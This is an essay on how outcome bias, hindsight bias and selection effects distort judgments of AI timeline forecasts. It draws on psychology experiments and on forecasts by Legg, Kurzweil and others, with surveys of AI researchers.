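# Outcome Bias in Judging Changes to AI Timelines

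## Timeline updates and how they can be judged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though forecasters define it in different ways. Some instead forecast transformative AI, which would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since 2020 many forecasters have moved their dates closer, some by decades. Other people now praise or mock forecasters for changing or keeping their dates, largely according to how AI seems to be going at the moment. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the habit of rating a judgment by its result. The habit is tempting here because it is easier to see whether a forecaster looks right this month than to find out whether they reasoned well.

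### What a timeline is

A careful forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have been reached by then. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median date is 2034, which means he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The median need not be the single most likely year, because distributions like this one have a long tail on the late side. Alexander keeps some probability past 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Anyone who calls him wrong just because AGI has not arrived by the start of 2035 has misread him, since he gave that outcome a 50% chance.

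Updating a timeline means changing that distribution. Forecasters sometimes report the change directly. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business site Inc. Russia. By the rules of probability, a change of that size is right if the news behind it was a little less than twice as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2028 as in a world where it doesn't.

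More often people report only that their median has moved, which can mislead because a median can move without the forecaster changing his mind. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander learns nothing else. He would remove the 25% he had placed on that period and scale up the rest of his distribution, which would move his median from 2034 to about 2039 (drawing straight lines between his three points). Critics would call that a retreat, although he would only be applying the forecast he had already published. Medians are also sensitive to changes in confidence where probability is spread thinly over many years. Between 2034 and 2045 Alexander adds little more than two percentage points of probability a year, so losing ten points of confidence would make his median about four years later.

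### The shortening since 2020

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives results from the first three waves. The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second milestone, "full automation of labor", arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. AI Impacts fielded a fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures given here for that wave come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

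| Survey wave | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labor by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

For HLMI in the 2022 wave Portfolio has 2059, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues.

These dates are usually called medians, and each is the median of an averaged forecast. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result need not match any actual researcher's view. The thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is also not any one person's update, because the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and had nearly four times as many respondents. The newcomers held much the same opinions as the rest, so the change in who answered probably explains little of the drop.

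Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put HLMI 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. Forecasts for tasks and for occupations were 56 years apart in the latest wave, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. But even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years, so the direction of change deserves much more trust than any single date.

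Forecasters outside the research community also moved their dates earlier. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The review adds that the Metaculus date had moved two years later over the preceding year. The Metaculus definition of AGI has four parts, one of which requires general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because of that requirement, but also too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

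The newest large update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is dated 10 November 2026 and comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. AI could reach it well before machines could do every task, so this date and the survey dates are not directly comparable.

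### Three questions about an update

A hypothetical doctoral student in history reads about the new language models in 2023, moves her median for AGI from 2060 to 2035, and leaves her programme to work on AI policy. Whether the evidence justified her update depends only on the ex ante evidence, meaning what she knew or could reasonably have found out in 2023. Whether her forecast was accurate depends on when AGI comes. Whether acting on it turned out well depends on many things, including her talent for policy, whether the field had jobs, and whether her old department survived. She might be very happy in her career even if her forecast was thirty years out, or find that her work made no difference even though she got the date right.

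A forecast is also harder to judge when people act to change the outcome. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but in the same post they urge companies to slow it. If companies do so and 2027 passes without the predicted advances, that will be weak evidence against the forecast.

Setting aside any action taken on it, a timeline update can rest on sound or unsound reasoning and turn out accurate or inaccurate, which gives four combinations. In a hypothetical case, AGI arrives in 2034 and everyone agrees that it has, though such agreement is unlikely. In 2023, an actuary had reviewed the published results, considered how surprising each would be if progress were slow and if it were fast, and moved her median from 2060 to 2036. Her reasoning was sound and her forecast was close. A historian of technology reviewed the same results just as carefully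 but gave more weight to earlier AI booms that had stalled. He kept his median at 2060 and wrote down what would change his mind. His forecast was off by 26 years, but his reasoning was also sound, because the evidence available in 2023 was compatible with both medians. An investor switched to 2034 because everyone at a dinner party had, and got the year exactly right through unsound reasoning. A columnist who found people with early forecasts insufferable announced 2090 without reading anything, so both the reasoning and the forecast were bad.

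Going by the headlines of 2034, the investor is a prophet and the historian belongs with the columnist. Now move the arrival to 2060. The historian becomes the wise one and the actuary the dupe, though neither of them did anything differently in 2023. ("Accurate" here means only that the median fell near the date. One arrival is a rough test of a whole distribution.)

### Resulting, outcome bias and hindsight bias

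Poker players call it "resulting" when someone judges the quality of a decision by its outcome. In *Thinking in Bets*, the former professional player Annie Duke (2018) illustrates this with the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. With 26 seconds left, the Seattle Seahawks trailed by four points and had the ball one yard from the New England Patriots' goal line. Nearly everyone expected Seattle's coach, Pete Carroll, to call for a handoff to his star runner. He called for a pass, New England intercepted it, and Seattle lost. The next day's headlines called it the worst call in the game's history.

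Duke points out that defenders had intercepted only about 2% of passes thrown from that spot over the previous fifteen seasons, and none of the 66 thrown that season. An incomplete pass would have left Seattle with two more chances to run the ball. She thinks the same newspapers would have called Carroll brilliant if the receiver had caught the ball.

Judging Carroll's call requires comparing the pass with a run, so the 2% figure alone does not prove him right. For that comparison, Duke relies on two analysts, Benjamin Morris and Brian Burke, who defended the call partly because it helped manage the clock. She allows that readers may reject their argument. Her complaint about the critics holds either way, because if a catch would have turned their scorn into praise, they were not assessing the call. Duke's website pairs the case with the 2018 Super Bowl, in which Philadelphia coach Doug Pederson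 earned high praise for a call that worked. She worries that people learn from such episodes to abandon good decisions that met with bad luck and repeat bad ones that met with good luck.

Hindsight bias is a different mistake from resulting, although the two often occur together. It means overestimating, once the result is known, how probable that result looked beforehand. Duke describes a chief executive who fired his company's president after comparing the firm with its competitors, hiring the man a coach and considering splitting his job. The replacements did badly. The chief executive called the firing his worst decision of the year, which was resulting, and said he should have known it would turn out badly, which was hindsight bias. An article in The Conversation uses Carroll's pass to illustrate the same "I knew it all along" effect and reports roughly 800 psychological publications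 on it.

Outcome bias, in the strict sense, is narrower than resulting. It means rating a judgment's quality by its result even when the rater already knows everything the person who made it knew, and so can learn nothing more about the reasoning from the result.

A single case shows how hindsight bias, outcome bias and resulting differ. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance by 2030, and it arrives in 2029. A critic who now insists that anyone in 2023 could see the chance was better than even is wrong about the old probability and shows hindsight bias. A critic who has read all her notes, agrees that 20% was reasonable given what was in them, and marks her down anyway shows outcome bias. A critic who has never seen the notes but concludes from the date alone that she must be a poor thinker is resulting. That conclusion is odd here, since things with a 20% chance happen often. But resulting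 isn't always silly, because a result may be weak evidence about reasoning that nobody can inspect.

### One arrival, with no agreed definition

Carroll's defenders could look up fifteen seasons of passes, but AGI arrives at most once, so there is no past rate to consult. Nor can anyone replay 2023 a hundred times and count how often short timelines turned out to be right. Forecasters are also all judged by the same event. If AGI comes early, everyone who shortened their timelines will look right, including both the actuary and the investor, so a thousand correct forecasters would provide much less evidence than a thousand separate tests.

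Researchers may not even agree on whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. 22.3% of respondents said it already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is small, so the percentages shouldn't carry much weight, but the disagreement is striking because it persisted after the pollsters had supplied a definition. Some of these researchers would judge a forecaster who had predicted AGI for 2026 to be right, and others would judge the same forecaster to be badly wrong.

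People judge timeline forecasts even though there is no arrival date yet to compare them with. In October, Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that nearly everybody had expected too little. The next month, Naam used data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Both are judging progress so far, by different measures.

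In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, about how forecasters handled the evidence they had. He told those who shortened their timelines that November that they "should have made a lot of these updates months ago", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their own work was moving. He could be right about this even if AGI turns out to be decades away, and its arrival in 2027 would not prove him right.

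## How knowing the result changes the judgment

Hindsight bias changes how likely people think a result was, while outcome bias directly changes how they rate the reasoning. Either can produce the same scornful headline, so psychologists separate them by controlling what people know about the odds.

### How likely the result looked beforehand

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes how students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they knew little about. One passage was about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and were fighting on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. Some students read only this. Other groups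 also read a final sentence giving the war's outcome, which differed between groups and was true for only one. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each of four outcomes had been.

| Ending | Mean probability from students who read no ending | Mean probability from students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
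| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought the passage pointed to a Gurkha victory. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four different events. In all 24, believing that an ending was true raised the probability students gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning the ending roughly doubled its odds, so a forecast of 20% would look in retrospect like one of about 33%.

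The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, if AGI arrives in 2029, people could easily come to see the impressive test results of 2023 as the obvious signal and dismiss the disappointing ones as noise.

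Giving a higher probability after learning the result isn't always a mistake, because people can learn from results. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain warfare favours defenders more than he had thought. Fischhoff therefore ran two further experiments in which he asked students to set the ending aside. In one, 80 students had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but knowing it still added 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students guessed what students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered, and knowing it added 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8. Guessing other students' answers is the closest of the three tasks to judging an old forecast, since it requires working out how things looked to somebody who could not know the result.

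Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in the open-science group FORRT's atlas of replications, lists three attempts at Fischhoff's study, two of which failed. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, successfully repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, reported one of the failures, a preregistered replication, and concluded that the original has low replicability.

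Two meta-analyses give a better estimate of the size of the effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the result would give it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it called small. That correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results nearly agree. Both may be somewhat high, since journals are more likely to publish positive findings and 83 of the 95 studies in the 2004 paper were published. The 1991 paper also found that the size of the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task, and that almanac-style factual questions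 can produce unusually large effects. Hindsight bias is probably real and modest on average, but it can't be assumed to add a fixed amount, such as ten points, to anyone's view of an AI forecast.

### How people remember their own forecasts

Fischhoff's students had no stake in the events they judged and had made no predictions about them. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested people's memory of forecasts they had made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Soviet authorities arresting a group of Jews trying to speak to him. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to write down the probabilities they had given, or to reconstruct any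 they had forgotten. The students then indicated which outcomes they thought had occurred.

Among students whose errors leaned one way or the other, about three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference of borderline significance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. If the same holds for AI, people will misremember their forecasts more after a predicted development arrives than after a year in which none does.

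These errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students reported that about a tenth of the events they had given no chance had occurred. Yet by their account, hardly any of the events they remembered putting below 30% had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth worry that a forecaster with such memories has little reason to improve, because she doesn't know how often she was wrong. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a discussion of the experiment for intelligence analysts, who forecast for a living. It includes the impression, not backed by measurements, that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

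The three forms of hindsight bias are distorted memory, an impression of inevitability and an impression of foreseeability. Suppose AGI arrives in 2029. A forecaster who wrote down a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and now recalls 40% has a distorted memory. Someone who now thinks AGI was bound to arrive by then, given so much money and so many chips, has an impression of inevitability. Someone who thinks any competent person could have seen it coming has an impression of foreseeability. A person can have one of these without the others. She might believe that AGI was inevitable because of an algorithm one company was developing in secret, and also that nobody outside the company could have predicted it. The impression of foreseeability makes a forecaster seem foolish, so without it she would have no reason to criticise an outsider who had expected AGI in 2060.

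*Hindsight bias in depression* measured all three in the same people, who imagined themselves in everyday situations that ended well or badly. Participants with more symptoms of depression judged the bad endings more foreseeable and more inevitable, and remembered having expected worse. They showed no such pattern for good endings. People who dread AI and people who look forward to it might likewise differ in how obvious its arrival seems afterwards, although nobody seems to have tested this.

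### How good the reasoning looks afterwards

Hindsight bias can't explain a harsh verdict when the critic knows the odds and the result hasn't altered them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey of the University of Pennsylvania accept that a result can be informative about a decision when the critic doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They therefore told their participants everything relevant, including the probabilities, to ensure that the result gave no further information about the decision.

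In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated the decisions in 15 medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

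Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The decision and its 8% risk were the same in both cases, but the rating fell from mildly correct to roughly neutral. Over all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70. Students rated the successful decision higher in 44% of individual comparisons, the failed one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. The equal ratings are partly due to the design, because every student saw both versions and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

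There was also a gap, of 0.48, in the surgical cases where the patient made the decision himself, which counts against the explanation that the students thought the physician knew something he hadn't shared. Baron and Hershey then tested a gamble, where there is nothing else to know. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, participants rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People who turn down a risk can therefore be judged by a result they never experienced. A doctoral student who stays in her history programme instead of moving into AI policy might be judged the same way once everyone knows how careers in AI policy turned out.

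Most participants did not think the result should affect their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the medical experiment whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had succeeded. Four of the eight said they hadn't taken the result into account, although all four had done so.

In another experiment, the bias also affected trust in the decision-maker. The participants were 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision-making, so they should have been hard to fool. Each imagined a classmate drawing from two decks of cards, with a red card winning $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and the other's composition was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card,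 which suggests that the unknown deck is less than half red, but not after a red card. A classmate who lost the first draw and switched had therefore chosen better than one who won it and switched. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. A successful forecaster could gain followers in the same way, even if her critics had handled the evidence better.

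Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, using publicly preregistered methods and predictions. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat a rating they had given to another. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had decided for himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are much larger than typical estimates of hindsight bias.

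The replication shows clearly that results change ratings, but it is weaker evidence that people do this against their own principles. Only 44 people, about 6% of the sample, said that the result should not count. They still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought that results should count, whereas most of Baron and Hershey's students had thought they should not. Some may have taken "a good decision" to mean one that worked. Aiyer and colleagues also warn that they tested only one scenario, and that they made participants confirm whether the operation succeeded before rating the decision, which may have drawn attention to the result. No one rated the decision without knowing the result, so the study can't show how much success raised the ratings and how much failure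 lowered them.

The reason for this effect is less clear. A bad result may bring the arguments against a decision to mind. Baron and Hershey asked people to rate the importance of each argument and found some support for this explanation, but only in some of their cases, and it could not account for the whole effect. Comments in the replication also fit this explanation. Some participants raised ethical concerns, mostly that the patient, not the physician, should have made the choice. Of those who read about a physician's decision, 29 raised such concerns when the patient died and 16 when he lived, though the physician had overstepped equally in both cases. Baron and Hershey also suggest that people apply too broadly the useful rule that bad results come from bad decisions, and that some believe in luck as a personal trait. One of their participants wrote that a good outcome shows that the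 physician "has good luck with his decisions".

### Coaches, reviewers and experts

Professionals make similar errors when their own jobs are at stake. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, who found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. The difference between losing by one point and winning by one is mostly luck, so it gives a coach little reason to change his strategy.

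Peer reviewers are more like the people who judge AI forecasts, because their job is to assess reasoning. In a 2010 experiment (also described by Aiyer and colleagues), Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers two versions of an invented manuscript that were identical except for the results. Reviewers recommended publication more often when the treatment had worked. A journal may have good reasons to prefer a study that found something, so this isn't pure outcome bias. In a 2021 economic experiment that avoids this problem, investment results changed how much people trusted a financial agent even when the results were due only to chance.

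Forecasters who turn out to be wrong tend to make the opposite error and give the result too little weight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts for some two decades. He reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when their predictions failed, many changed their minds less than their own earlier statements required. Some said that they had almost been right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more determined plotters. Others said that their predictions were merely early. Experts who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

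These excuses are sometimes true. The coup might have succeeded, and a forecast can be early without being foolish. With AI timelines, the forecaster's original probabilities help separate a fair defence from an excuse. If someone gave AGI a 95% chance by 2034 and it hasn't arrived by then, "I was only a few years early" doesn't explain why he was so sure.

### How far the findings apply to AI timelines

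None of these experiments tested judgments of AI forecasts, and no published study appears to have done so. The nearest is probably the Nixon study, which at least concerned real predictions about unique events. The evidence for outcome bias comes mainly from decisions with stated odds, such as the 8% risk of death or the 80% chance of $300. Nobody in 2023 could look up the probability that AGI would arrive by 2030, so hindsight bias and outcome bias could both affect how people judge a forecast made then. If AGI arrives in 2034, a critic might condemn the historian who kept his median at 2060 because she now thinks the evidence obviously favoured an earlier date, because she blames him for the 26-year error itself, or for both reasons, and she probably couldn't tell which.

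Outcome bias may therefore be stronger in judgments of AI timelines than in the experiments, but it may also be weaker. A critic of a timeline rarely knows everything the forecaster knew, so some of the weight she gives to the result may be legitimate. A timeline also differs from a decision about whether to operate because it can be wrong by a little or a lot, and no experiment shows whether people mark forecasters down in proportion to the size of the error or only judge them right or wrong.

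Memory errors should be easier to catch when a forecast is written down. Scott Alexander has published his 25%, 50% and 75% dates, so neither he nor his critics need to rely on memory. But most people with opinions about AI never wrote down a probability, so they can come to believe they expected what happened, with no record to contradict them.

People may misremember their old AI timelines years before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people's memories of their earlier estimates shifted when they learned the true values of other things in the same domain. The same people also got better at estimating new items. If forecasts behave like those estimates, each impressive new model could make people remember their old timelines as a little shorter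 than they were.

Psychologists could test much of this now. They could show people a forecast from 2023 and its reasoning, then ask one group to suppose that AGI arrived in 2029 and another to suppose that it had not arrived by 2060. Both groups would rate the reasoning. A third group would rate it without being given an outcome, a comparison that Aiyer and colleagues lacked. This group will be hard to recruit once AGI has arrived, because almost everyone will know the outcome.

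## Which forecasts are remembered once a date is known

Someone without hindsight bias or outcome bias can still misjudge forecasters if she hears only about those whose dates were close. Suppose 100 people each pick a year at random from 2025 to 2050, and AGI arrives in 2034. Three of the 26 possible years (2033, 2034 and 2035) are within a year of the arrival, so about 11 or 12 people will have come that close. The same is true for any arrival year from 2026 to 2049. The chance that nobody comes that close is about one in 200,000. Journalists looking for people who predicted the date would almost certainly find some, even if none of the 100 knew anything about AI.

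Real forecasters don't pick dates at random, but there are a lot of them. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine learning researchers, cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. With that many on record, almost any arrival date in the next few decades would make someone look prescient.

### The forecaster's dilemma

A similar problem arises when people examine forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) give the example of economists who gained a reputation for superior foresight because they had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08. We can't tell whether they deserved it without also knowing how many crises they had predicted that never came. The dilemma in the title is that if the public checks forecasts only after a calamity, always predicting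 calamity becomes a good strategy and honest forecasters look bad.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated cases. The outcome in each case is a number that averages zero and usually falls between −2 and 2. A third of its variance comes from a signal that forecasters can see in advance, and the rest is noise. An ideal forecaster reports the signal, an uninformed forecaster always reports zero, and an "extremist" reports the signal plus 2.5.

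| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the least accurate of the three forecasters over all cases, but the most accurate on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes are high mostly because of unforeseeable noise. They average about 2.06, and the signal accounts for only a third of that, so the ideal forecaster typically says 0.69 and is 1.37 too low. The extremist says 3.19, which is only 1.13 too high. He knows nothing that the ideal forecaster doesn't, but the mistake he makes every time happens to move his forecast in the right direction in these cases.

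The ideal forecaster also wins on extreme cases when the signal is strong enough. AGI dates are probably nowhere near that predictable, since AI researchers' answers moved by 17 years when surveyors asked the question differently. If AGI arrives unusually early, people who always expect sudden change will therefore look wiser than they are. Some scoring rules emphasise extreme cases without rewarding forecasters who always predict them, but those rules need probabilities, and many AI forecasters have only named a year.

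### Sorting by forecast instead of by result

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains how to avoid this mistake, using the example of supermarket sales. An evaluator can select products by how much they sold and check the forecasts, or select them by forecast and check the sales. Starting from the sales makes even a perfect forecaster look biased, though most people find it more natural because sales are the hard facts. Consider the products that sold nothing on a given day. The forecaster predicts an average, which is always above zero, so he overestimated every one of them. To avoid this, he would have had to predict zero for products that do sometimes sell.

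The same thing happens with probabilities. A hypothetical analyst estimates, for 120 inventions, the chance that each will be on sale within ten years.

| Her forecast | Inventions | Arrived | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Her probabilities exactly matched the outcomes in every row. Suppose a magazine runs an article about the 20 inventions that arrived. She had given them 30% on average, and half of them only 10%, so she seems to have lacked imagination. Then a writer for a website lists the inventions that never arrived, finds ten to which she gave a 50% chance, and says she fell for the hype. A colleague who gave every invention 90% would score better than her on the magazine's list, and one who gave every invention 0% would score better than her on the website's.

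Nobody can draw up such a table for AGI, which arrives at most once. But a judge can still group forecasts by something settled before the outcome, by looking at all the dated predictions one person made or at everyone who relied on the same argument, instead of starting with the year AGI arrived and looking for whoever predicted it.

### Kurzweil and Legg

If AGI arrives around 2029, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg will probably get most of the credit for predicting it. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has long forecast that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. For most of his career, Legg has given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028.

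Legg's forecast is not independent of Kurzweil's. Legg formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, according to his October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast and a TIME profile from the same year. He took from the book the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could exploit it very valuable, so people would probably find some. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that big things would follow. If AGI arrives in 2029, the two forecasts should count as little more than one success.

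Legg's blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) gives 2025 as his most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his expected value, with 90% confidence that it would fall between 2018 and 2036. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. He thought neuroscientists were close to understanding how the brain learns from rewards, which would give AI designers useful hints. He guessed that within about ten years machine learning researchers would have algorithms good enough for the harder job of replacing the cerebral cortex.

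The post doesn't mention the growth of data, the part of Legg's reasoning that looks most impressive today. That part comes from an account he gave more than twenty years later. He may well have thought of it in 2001, but he could also be misremembering, as the students did with their Nixon forecasts after only a few months.

If AGI arrives near 2029 in the form of very large models trained on enormous amounts of data, that would support Legg's claim that the algorithms would be found once computing power and data were plentiful. It would give much less support to his expectation that neuroscience would guide the search. His forecast of computing power can already be checked, and it was nearly right, since the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations per second on the standard test did so in 2022.

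If AGI arrived in 2029, that would not show that Legg was justified in being so confident about the date. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments under the 2009 post that people with similar expertise disagreed with Legg, so a 90% range only 18 years wide needed some explanation. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but he admitted that his sample was quite likely biased. Shulman's objection seems a good one, and it would still stand if AGI arrived in the middle of Legg's range. Other people's wider forecasts would also be consistent with a 2029 arrival. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports the views of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose median answers gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. Their forecasts would get little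 attention if AGI arrived in 2029, even though that date is well within what they expected.

In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he still gave it 50% by 2028, and predicted that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, although he had only said 50%. His objection is fair, since he thought it equally likely that AGI would not arrive by then. For the same reason, he could claim only limited credit if it did.

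People may also praise him for never wavering, but it is unclear whether his view stayed the same. Joining his 2011 figures with straight lines gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2023 and another 20% over the next five years. Once 2023 had passed without AGI, those figures implied only about a 29% chance by the end of 2028. To go on saying 50%, he needed new evidence favouring an early arrival by about 2.5 to one, so keeping the same date was itself an update. However, he also published a smooth curve in 2011, with a mean of 2028 and much less weight on late dates. On that curve, the chance would have been about 46%, and he would have needed hardly any new evidence.

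The milestone has also become more specific. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that the 50 percent chance is for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expects "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, his admirers could count the forecast as correct while his critics wait for full AGI.

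Sorting forecasts by argument brings in forecasters whom a search for successful ones would miss. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, quotes the robotics pioneer Hans Moravec, who was confident in 1988 that exponential growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to the Archive, the growth continued as he expected but the abilities didn't follow. A test of how well the growth of computing power predicts the date of AGI has to include Moravec as well as Kurzweil and Legg, who started from much the same trend but arrived at dates nearly two decades from his.

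### Lists of failed predictions

The Archive selects by outcome in the other direction. It labels every forecast either "closed (falsified)" or "open", with no label for one that came true, so its closed entries would have a failure rate of 100% however good AI forecasters were. Some of the forecasts were badly wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The collection shows that eminent people have been confidently wrong about AI, but not how often. Its entries for forecasts made between 1958 and 2017 are also all claims that machines would soon do more than they could, with none from people who wrongly predicted that machines wouldn't do something.

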